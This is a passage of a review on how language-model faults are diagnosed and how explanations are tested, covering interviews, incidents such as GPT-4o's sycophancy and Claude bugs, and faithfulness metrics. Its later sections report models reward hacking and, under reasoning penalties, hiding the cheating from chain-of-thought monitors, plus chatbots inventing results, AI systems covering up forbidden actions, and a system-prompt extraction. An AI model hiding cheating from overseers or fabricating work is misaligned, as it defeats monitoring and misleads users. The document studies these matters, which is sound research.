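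About half of the respondents (52.0%) agreed that complex prompts involve too many variables to test with confidence. About two thirds (65.6%) said tests in which one language model grades another are unreliable, and that they often have to repeat these tests to find out whether a failure is real. Most (76.6%) reported spending manual effort on testing. Van der Maden and colleagues cite the 76.6% as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, but it is the share of respondents who reported manual effort. These percentages are rough because there were so few responses, but they fit the interviews. An engineer whose team had no data scientist said they didn't know what was going on or how to fix it.

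Microsoft's developers also work under privacy rules that prevent them from reading what commercial customers type and what the model answers, an obstacle that a small firm might not face. They rely instead on indirect signs, such as how often the model apologises or whether customers keep the text it produced. These signs may show that something is wrong, but developers who can't see a message can't delete a sentence from it and run it again to see whether the answer changes.

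### How some teams cope

A few of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had found ways to make their results more useful. One data scientist lists the outcomes a product must avoid and works out what could lead to them. Each of these hazards becomes a requirement with its own tests, so when a test fails, the team knows which requirement the product has broken. At the clinic, one requirement might be that the model never misses a report of breathing trouble in a refill request. The firm would learn much more from a failed test than from a drop in average accuracy, though it still wouldn't know why the model broke the requirement.

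Other teams collect more specific complaints. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in many chatbots don't show what went wrong, so one team added a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction. A man who works on educational software keeps a list of exactly what he dislikes in outputs and gives it to a language model, which picks out weak passages for him to judge. He finds these examples more useful than a score.

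Van der Maden and colleagues also recommend changing one thing at a time, measuring the effect and writing it down. They contrast this with a team that often threw everything out and started again because it couldn't isolate the problem. The advice is sensible, but changing one thing at a time can miss faults that depend on a combination. Six components with two versions each can be combined in 64 ways, and a team using this method would test only seven of them. Differences between versions can also be due to chance. One interviewee's model worked "two times in five". By the usual statistical formula, a team would need roughly 100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to three times in five, so a developer learns very little from trying a changed prompt five times.

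Yet many teams start with informal checks. Twelve of the 19 interviewees described "vibe checks", in which they try out the product and see whether the answers feel right. Nahar and colleagues treat manual testing mostly as a burden that better tools might relieve. Van der Maden and colleagues think some of it is necessary, because people have to decide what a good answer is. They give the example of a voice system for cars that did something only roughly related to a user's request. The engineers called it a bug, but the user was delighted. The example supports their view that a fixed metric can miss what matters to people, but it doesn't show that a vibe check can find the cause of a fault. They also acknowledge that their background in design and social research shapes how they read the interviews.

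No one has compared teams that use these strategies with similar teams that don't. One team reported that keeping its evaluation material had saved it weeks, but we don't know how much of that time it would have saved anyway.

### How users manage without an explanation

Users have fewer options than developers. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at one American university between May and September 2025 for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. All but one used language models, mostly ChatGPT, and 35 mentioned that models make things up.

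Most of the students kept using a model they distrusted. Thirty-two rephrased their prompts until the answer improved, 31 checked answers against other sources and 12 compared several models. Twenty-two gave up using a model for particular tasks. One of them, who had asked for research papers and kept getting invented ones, decided that sorting through these took at least as long as finding real papers. Thirty-three justified their remaining use by limiting it to certain tasks, typically tedious ones in which mistakes did little harm.

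Viana and colleagues describe this as a cycle. A failure alerts the student to a risk, and the student finds a way to reduce it and then a reason to accept the risk that remains, until the next failure. They argue that we shouldn't take continued use as a sign of satisfaction, since many students felt unable to stop. Seventeen cited the demands of their institution. Nine of the 15 who weren't native speakers said they needed the model to compete in English. Pressure wasn't the only reason for use, though, as 29 of the 36 students also said the model saved them time or effort.

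These students are learning to predict a model without understanding how it works. The interviews don't show how accurate their predictions are. A student who trusts a model with code but not with references may be right about its strengths, or may just find invented references easier to spot than errors in code.

None of the strategies that Viana and colleagues counted involves asking the model why it gave an answer. The interview guide had no question about such explanations, so some students may have asked for them and not mentioned it. It is also possible that students don't find them useful.

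Twenty of the 36 students also held two views of the model, switching between seeing it as a machine and seeing it as a person. One called it "just a mathematical framework" that they couldn't trust, but also thanked it and felt bad about being rude to it. Viana and colleagues suggest that switching helps people put up with the model's faults, and that designers who impose a single accurate picture might remove this benefit. They also suggest that seeing the model as a person makes its mistakes easier to forgive, which could lead people to rely on it too much. The interviews are good evidence that students hold both views, but experiments are needed to test how this affects their judgement.

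The students could also report only the errors they noticed. One student had relied on ChatGPT for statistics code for so long that they forgot how to set up a basic table of data. Later, the student noticed that a graph stayed the same no matter what data they put in, and discovered that the code contained a function that generated the results they had hoped to see. If the function had produced slightly different results each time, the student might never have found it or told Viana and colleagues about it.

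## What deployed systems have shown

Records of real use can capture mistakes that nobody would mention in an interview. A conversation log preserves a false answer even if the user believed it, and a company investigating a fault can check what it changed and when. But logs contain only the conversation, and companies choose which faults to write about.

### What users expect a chatbot to do

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations that people had between April 2023 and May 2024 with a free chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The chatbot's code is public, so we know that it couldn't open web pages, run programs, produce images or remember earlier conversations. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for prompts that assumed it could do these things.

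Their preliminary study drew on 500 conversations. The revised 2026 version started with 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code. Language models flagged possible misconceptions, and at least one researcher read each flagged conversation. After the researchers removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained, of which 450 contained at least one misconception. Four kinds accounted for nearly all of the misconceptions.

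| What the user assumed the chatbot could do | Example | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read web pages | "read these links carefully and learn from them" | 221 | 25.3% |
| Work as a calculator | "what is 9+10" | 85 | 25.9% |
| Run code | "can you run the above code and test if it works" | 84 | 35.7% |
| Produce images, plots or sound | "draw a picture for function gauss(0,1)" | 62 | 62.9% |

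The other four kinds were rare. Some users expected the chatbot to remember an earlier conversation, control their computer or know the latest version of a piece of software. Five users tried to reset the conversation with a command. One of them typed "clear", and the model answered "Understood!" although no such command existed.

The refusal figures are approximate, because they come from an automatic search for phrases such as "I cannot". When the model didn't refuse, it sometimes added a caveat or offered a program the user could run. At other times it made something up. One user listed eleven numbers and asked which add up to 389. The model wrote a program to find out, then displayed invented results, with two combinations that each included a number not on the list. Another user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the model replied that it had set one.

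Some users repeatedly asked the chatbot to read web pages, which it could not do. Of the 144 internet addresses that sent such requests, 26 (18%) did so in more than one conversation. The 62 requests for images and the like came from 62 different addresses. One explanation is that people notice when a picture doesn't appear but may not notice that a summary of a web page is invented. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that users whose requests visibly failed may have left.

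Users can't reliably learn how a chatbot works by asking it. One user, who was playing a game like chess, told the model to pick moves by calling a random function. The model generated a reply saying that the function had returned a 3, and described its numbers as "purely hypothetical examples" only after repeated questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want applications to display their abilities outside the conversation, for example with icons, and make clear which common abilities are missing. An explanation of the model's internals wouldn't supply this information, since a developer can connect the same model to a search engine in one product and not in another.

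A prompt is also weak evidence of what someone believes. A person who asks a chatbot to run code may be testing it or may have pasted in homework without reading it closely. The 450 conversations are about 4% of those screened, but the screening probably missed some. Many newer assistants can search the web and run code, so their users presumably make different mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

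The update combined several changes to the model's training, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A team can miss this kind of fault if it tests one change at a time. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem only to too much focus on short-term feedback.

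Before release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's required pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The case supports van der Maden and colleagues' view that informal "vibe checks" can pick up problems that metrics miss, though these impressions don't identify what to fix.

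OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this quickly because restoring an old version doesn't require knowing why the new one misbehaves.

Neither account mentions examining the model's internal activity. Monitoring that activity for flattery might have detected the problem, but only if someone had thought to look for flattery. In that case, an ordinary test of the model's answers would probably have detected it too.

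People outside OpenAI had less information. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, and compared it with the prompt used after the rollback to see which wording might have caused the flattery. Comparing two prompts can show how the wording changed but not whether the change affected the model's behavior, and no prompt contains the reward signals that OpenAI blamed.

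### Faults in the software around Claude

A model can also give bad answers when nothing is wrong with its weights. In August and September 2025, three bugs in the software that runs Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail.

The first bug appeared on 5 August, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected only 0.8% of requests at first, so a tester who sent one request an hour would run into it about once every five days. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, and the share of affected requests rose, peaking at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had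 many messages misrouted, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first.

Anthropic introduced the second bug on 25 August. A faulty configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so a user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The third bug arose at about the same time from new code for picking each token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A fault in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a chip) caused this method to sometimes drop the most probable token. An older workaround had hidden the fault, but engineers had removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

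Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked much like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, as they do at Microsoft. The compiler bug was especially hard to diagnose because it could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools.

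Specific complaints from users helped engineers isolate the bugs, and the engineers reproduced the compiler fault in a short program. They reversed the faulty configuration on 2 September. They corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the routing bug first appeared, but the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms until 16 September. They withdrew the code that triggered the compiler bug in stages between 4 and 12 September.

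The postmortem doesn't mention interpretability methods, and it is hard to see how they could have helped with the compiler bug. The software could discard the right word after the network had given it the highest probability, so even a completely faithful explanation of the network's computation would have revealed no error.

Claude Code's users began complaining again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the application. The API was unaffected, so hourly checks of API endpoints, like those in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, wouldn't have detected these changes.

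| Change | Introduced | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reasoned less by default, to shorten delays | 4 March | Users found it less intelligent | 7 April |
| The software deleted old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn | 26 March | The model was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools | 10 April |
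| A new line in the system prompt limited the length of the model's messages | 16 April | The model wrote worse code | 20 April |

The reduction in reasoning was a deliberate trade-off, which Anthropic reversed when users objected. The deletion bug was accidental and got past human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. It occurred only in sessions resumed after a long break, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Its engineers later asked two models to review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

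The limit on message length had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers later checked its effect by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of tests. In one test, performance was 3% lower with the limit for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Removing a line to see what changes is the same method as deleting the sentence about the refill from a patient's message, and application developers can use it without access to the weights. The method doesn't explain why a length limit makes the code worse, but Anthropic was able to remove the line without that explanation.

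The deletion bug was also an unplanned test of whether a model's chain of thought affects its behavior. The model behaved differently when the software removed its earlier reasoning, so that reasoning must have influenced what it did next. But the reasoning may still have been an incomplete or inaccurate account of why the model acted as it did.

### How a habit spread from version to version

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows this fault through several versions and traces it to training.

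After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits and included the word "goblin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen it a few times. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

The habit grew much stronger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model, and one option, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were nearly 80 times as frequent with "Nerdy" as in the rest of ChatGPT.

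The Nerdy personality had a system prompt that asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's programming tool, to look for a cause in training by comparing responses that mentioned these creatures with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the responses with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

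But the models mentioned goblins even without the Nerdy prompt. The researchers tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. They concluded that the habit had spread beyond the personality in which OpenAI had rewarded it. One likely route is that developers train models partly on text from earlier versions. If that text mentions goblins, the next version learns to mention them more often.

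OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it still had the habit of using them when it came out. Nearly six months after the first signs, OpenAI was relying on an instruction it had added to Codex's prompt, which told the new model to avoid the subject but didn't remove the underlying habit.

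As in the GPT-4o case, the fault was in the model itself, but OpenAI found the cause by comparing outputs and reward scores and describes no inspection of the model's internal activity. A user could have noticed that the Nerdy personality often mentioned goblins, but only the developer could check which responses training had rewarded.

Comparing versions is harder when the behaviour can't be counted as easily as a word. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in the March version to 10% in the June version. Critics pointed out that the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, so an answer could fail the test even if the code was correct. The change would have mattered to a developer whose software ran the answers directly, but it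 wasn't evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

Comparing models by name can also mislead. In March 2026, someone using Opus 4.6 through Claude Code would have seen its behaviour change even though the model was the same.

### Which faults become public

Companies decide which incidents to describe, and public pressure seems to influence the decision. Simon Willison, a software developer, criticised OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o update as "relatively thin". Willison (2025) welcomed the second, published days later, and compared it to a good report on a service outage. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* recounts that OpenAI explained the goblins only after publishing the prompt for Codex, in which the instruction to avoid them appears twice.

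Explanations can also come late. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the Claude Code faults, while users assumed they were doing something wrong. LeadDev argues that developers need information during an incident as well as a detailed report afterwards. Anthropic had done somewhat better the previous September, when it posted updates on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) before publishing the postmortem.

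All these faults affected many people who could tell that something had changed. Most faults probably leave no public record. If the clinic's model marks the inhaler message as routine, the patient never sees the label, and the nurse who eventually reads the message may blame the delay on a busy day. Even if the software firm found the refill rule, it might correct it without telling anyone. We therefore can't use the published cases to estimate how common different kinds of fault are, and for most of the causes we have only the companies' own accounts.

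### Interpretability tools in use

The four incidents don't prove that interpretability methods are useless for finding faults. A company may have tried the methods without success, or used them without mentioning them in its report. Some laboratories describe using them on current models.

Anthropic has developed natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into English. According to The Bleeding Edge's *Episode Briefing W19* (2026), a weekly summary of AI news, the company used them to diagnose a real bug in the language output of Claude Opus 4.6. This is the clearest example of an interpretability tool helping with an ordinary fault, but the account is second-hand. It is also unclear whether engineers could have found the bug as quickly by comparing outputs, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

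Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms inside neural networks. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It has helped investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Logs record what the model did, but investigators often also want to know what it was "thinking", or what in its situation led it to act.

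Developers could once rely more on a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, a finding from its system card (the testing report released with a model). OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, developers will have more need for methods that read a model's internal activity directly. But Lindsey works on these methods, and the update explains the team's priorities; it does not measure how often the methods have found a cause that other methods missed.

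In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described how their team at Google DeepMind made a similar change, moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards practical problems. Both teams have in effect taken Suzuki and Wang's advice to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a purpose.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), two analysts at the bank Barclays, proposed using interpretability tools in finance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. They suggested that a bank could watch these features for signs of bias or invented facts, and adjust them to change the model's output. They ran their experiments on GPT-2 and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, and acknowledged that the approach was not yet widely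 adopted.

By October 2026 the two analysts had a method for monitoring AI in this way, which they discussed in Cesa and Cardona Castellanos's (2026) podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*. Their 2025 experiments are evidence that the tools can be applied to financial text, but not that the tools catch faults in a bank's live systems. A bank that reaches a model only through an API would also have to rely on the provider for the monitoring.

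## Automated tests of explanations

Developers told Dhaini and colleagues that there was no agreed way to check whether an explanation was right. Researchers have proposed many automatic checks. Most of them change something, such as the input or the model's written reasoning, and compare the result with what the explanation implies should happen. A computer can run such a test thousands of times without recruiting participants. But no test measures a model's reasons directly. Each measures something that researchers expect to correlate with faithfulness, so a poor explanation can sometimes score well.

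### Deleting the highlighted words

If a highlight explanation is right about which words mattered, deleting them should change the output. Sun describes two common scores based on this idea. Write *p*(text) for the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it reads that text. Then

comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(highlighted words alone)

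A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness, because the model needed the words, and low on sufficiency, because the words were enough.

Suppose the clinic's model gives "routine" a probability of 0.95 for the inhaler message, and the explanation highlights "refill". Without that word, the probability falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.65. When the message contains only "refill", the probability is 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both results suggest that the highlight is right.

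But without "refill", the message begins "Could I get a of my inhaler?", and the model saw few messages like that in training. Perhaps patients in distress make more typing mistakes, and the model learned to mark garbled messages as urgent. Deleting "get" would then lower the probability of "routine" too. The software firm can delete other words for comparison, but it can't be sure that the model reacts to every gap in the same way. Replacing the word doesn't necessarily help because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, the usual replacements, such as random tokens or zeros, are also unlike the training data. SHAP has the same weakness, since it calculates its scores from altered inputs of this kind.

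The test can also miss a word that mattered. If either "refill" or "inhaler" is enough for the model to treat a request as routine, deleting one when both are present barely changes the output.

Researchers have tried to make the test fairer. Sun describes versions that weaken a word's numerical representation instead of deleting the word, and others that combine the results of several deletions into one score. Madsen and colleagues train their model on text with masked words, so that gaps are normal input. The software firm can't retrain its model, but it can rewrite the sentence as "Could I ask about my inhaler?" This reads naturally but changes what the patient wants, so a different label might be reasonable.

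A highlight that passes a test may still be of little use. Sun found that even highlights with high faithfulness scores weren't necessarily good at showing when a model relies on a document supplied with the question. Testing highlights by deleting words also skews comparisons between methods, because it favors those that find important words by deleting them.

### Why gradients and probes can mislead

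Gradients avoid the garbled text because they require no deletion, but they measure only the effect of tiny changes. A nurse wants to know what would have happened without the word. Removing the word is a much larger change, and its effect can be very different.

Suppose a model adds up evidence for "routine" into a total *z* and turns it into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For one message the total is 6, of which "refill" contributes 8 and the other words −2. The probability is 0.998. The curve is almost flat there, with a slope of about 0.0025, so judging by the gradient, removing "refill" would lower the probability by about 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. In fact the total would fall to −2 and the probability to 0.12. Taking the gradient of *z* would solve the problem in this example, but a real network contains many such curves between the input and the output. Madsen and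 colleagues note that users cannot easily tell whether a model is close enough to linear for its gradients to be reliable.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, for example to predict whether a message mentions breathing trouble. If the probe is right 95% of the time, the activity must contain that information, but the model may not use it. The clinic's model could encode the breathing trouble and still mark the message as routine because of the refill. A software firm that relied on the probe might then wrongly tell the clinic that its model takes breathing trouble into account.

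Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes were accurate even on representations that researchers had randomised, so some of the accuracy can come from the probe itself. One refinement is to erase the information a probe detects from the model's internal activity and see whether the output changes. Madsen and colleagues accept that refinements prevent some false conclusions, but argue that a gap remains between the information a model has and the information it uses. Similarly, in work from 2026 that they cite, random versions of sparse autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on some of the usual tests, which suggests that those tests are poor.

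### Hints that change the answer

Researchers test self-explanations by adding something to the input and checking whether the explanation mentions it. They cannot delete the explanation from the input, because it is not part of it. Sun describes one such test, in which researchers insert a word. If the prediction changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

The hint test applies this idea to the chain of thought. At the clinic, a tester could take a message that the model marks as urgent and add, "The receptionist thinks this one is routine." If the model now answers "routine", the tester reads its reasoning to see whether the receptionist comes up. The result is usually a rate:

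mention rate = cases where the answer switched to the hint and the reasoning mentions it / all cases where the answer switched to the hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models hints about the answer, either through the position of the right answer or through an opinion that the user expressed. They found that models could follow such a hint and write plausible reasoning that did not mention it.

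Those models hadn't been trained to reason at length before answering, a later technique that might have made their reasoning more complete. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of models that had been. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

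A low rate of mentioning the hint is fairly strong evidence that the reasoning leaves out things that matter, but it can have other causes. Models pick tokens partly by chance, so some answers would have switched without the hint, and in those cases the reasoning correctly omits it. Testers can estimate how many by asking the original question several times. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), whom Sun cites, object that a model with limited space for reasoning may write an incomplete account, which they distinguish from an unfaithful one. The distinction matters less to a nurse, who is misled either way if she assumes the account is complete.

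A high rate of mentioning the hint is weaker evidence than it seems. The model may mention the receptionist's opinion because it is conspicuous, yet never mention that it treats refill requests as routine. The tester knew to look for the opinion because she had added it herself, but nobody at the clinic knows about the refill rule, so nobody would think to look for it in the reasoning.

Other tests change the reasoning itself. If someone replaces "the patient wants a refill" with "the patient can't breathe" halfway through and the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that step. But it may store the same information in its weights, so some researchers try to make it unlearn the content of a step. However, Sun reports that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the score substantially.

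These tests don't all seem to measure the same thing. Sun trained models to do better on one measure of faithfulness, but the gains didn't consistently carry over to other measures. Training a model to acknowledge hints may therefore leave it no more open about anything else.

### Penalties that hide shortcuts

Training can also make reasoning less informative. In reinforcement learning, models sometimes earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a program might stop its tests early so that it appears to pass them. Naru News describes research by OpenAI from 2025 in which a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught this trick 60% of the time, while one that also read the reasoning caught it 95% of the time. When researchers penalised another model for what it wrote in its reasoning, it used tricks less often but stopped mentioning them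 in its reasoning.

Google later did something similar by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a penalty for taking shortcuts that Google had unintentionally applied to a model's written reasoning. The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes them from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

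| During the training run | Change |
|---|---|
| Language about hacking in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If we take the 26% as a rough guide to the increase in hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

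In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning (presumably from whatever applied the penalty), mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the other run, although we can't tell from two small runs how large the effect would be in another model.

A penalty may lead a model to leave its cheating out of its reasoning even if the penalty doesn't target cheating. The forum post *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. The model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning described solving the problem properly. One plausible explanation is that honest reasoning about cheating would have been unlike anything the earlier model wrote.

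OpenAI's researchers expect the difficulty to grow. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), they measured how well models perform without written reasoning and how much models can control what they write in it. Better base models performed better without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase models' control over it. Although the researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, a mention rate from 2025 is no guide to a model that a clinic might use now.

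### A second model as the predictor

Researchers can also measure simulatability without human subjects. In automated simulatability, a second language model, often called a simulator or judge, predicts the first model's answers with and without explanations.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used counterfactual questions to test models' explanations of their own answers. Their method takes a model's answer and explanation, generates related questions, and works out which answers the explanation would lead a reader to expect. It then asks the model those questions and counts how often the model gives the expected answer. The clinic model's false explanation, "routine, because the symptoms are mild", would lead to wrong predictions about refill requests with severe symptoms. Chen and colleagues found that models often did not answer as their explanations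 implied.

This method works with any explanation that a judge can read, so it can compare different kinds. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave three small models questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which the passage didn't answer. They collected the reasoning the models wrote before each answer and the explanations they wrote after it. They also used a method related to SHAP to find the sentence or word that had most influenced each answer, and put it into a template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Over 1,204 pairs of questions, the explanations changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy by the following number of percentage points.

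| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

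Single words were useless, and rewording the evidence to make it more fluent removed most of its value. Much of the advantage of a chain of thought may have nothing to do with the model, so it may not be the best guide to how the model works.

Hong and Roth write that the judge sees the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If the judge did not see the passage, an explanation that quoted it would help by supplying facts. One of their examples is consistent with this. Without an explanation, the judge guessed 1890 when asked for the year an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. After reading in the chain of thought that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

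Hong and Roth's own checks support this. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence raised the judge's accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential one, so the choice of sentence mattered, but even a random one helped. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 when it predicted the other two models' answers. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

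The results also depend on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, Llama's chain of thought still gave a gain of 17.9 points, but the gain from the most influential sentence fell to 3.9. Hong and Roth do not determine how closely any judge's predictions resemble people's, which would require experiments with people.

### High scores without explanations

A judge can also do well because it knows the subject. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in ConSim, a test of concept explanations that Poché and Jourdan helped develop a year earlier.

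In ConSim, the first model is a classifier that sorts texts, such as short biographies by profession or film reviews by whether they are favourable. The simulator reads a description of the task. Depending on the version of the test, it may also see 20 texts with the classifier's labels, and explanations of how the classifier works. It then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts. The texts are chosen so that the classifier is wrong about half of them overall, so a simulator that always gave the correct label, rather than the classifier's, would score about 0.5.

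Yet on several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 without examples or explanations, given only the task description and the class names. The classifier was right on half of the texts, so a simulator that agreed with it on all of those would score only 0.5 from them. To reach 0.7, it must also have predicted at least 0.2 / 0.5 = 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The same texts probably mislead both models, such as a biography of a surgeon that mostly describes her teaching.

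Explanations did little to raise the simulators' scores. Poché and colleagues tested three types of explanation (concepts, word scores and written explanations) with four simulators. For three of the simulators, concept explanations usually raised the score by one to three points. Word scores gave a statistically significant gain with only one simulator, and written explanations with none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse when it had explanations.

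The quality of a concept explanation made surprisingly little difference to the score. To explain how the classifier recognised dentists, one method displayed words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another displayed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solved the task themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers. With film reviews, simulators that had seen no examples gave the right label more than 90% of the time, so they agreed with the classifier only about half the time. Telling them explicitly to imitate another classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most clearly with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator's own judgement was less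 useful. Poché and colleagues add that these results don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations, since the explanations may have contained little new information.

ConSim partly addresses this problem with another version of the test, which replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0" so that a simulator can't get far without the examples or explanations. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing the class names. Poché and colleagues showed this with an invented explanation that gives "surgeon" as the concept for Class_0, for example, and contains nothing about how the classifier works. It scored 0.022 higher than the best real method and 0.138 higher than no explanation when the class names were hidden, but did no better than no explanation when they were visible.

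Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve this, because "teeth" identifies the dentists just as well. So a real method can rank first because its concepts happen to be good clues to the class names.

Poché and colleagues recommend several changes to such tests:

- Include more of the classifier's mistakes, since these are what distinguish it from a model that is simply right.
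- Add a baseline that only leaks the names of the classes, and distrust any ranking in which it wins.
- Use several simulators, preferably more capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test with enough random selections of texts to get stable results, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose tasks that are new or difficult enough that simulators can't solve them from what they already know.

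Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. A stronger simulator might use explanations better. It would also get the right answers more often on its own, so it might need explanations less on ordinary texts and make wrong predictions more confidently where the classifier makes mistakes.

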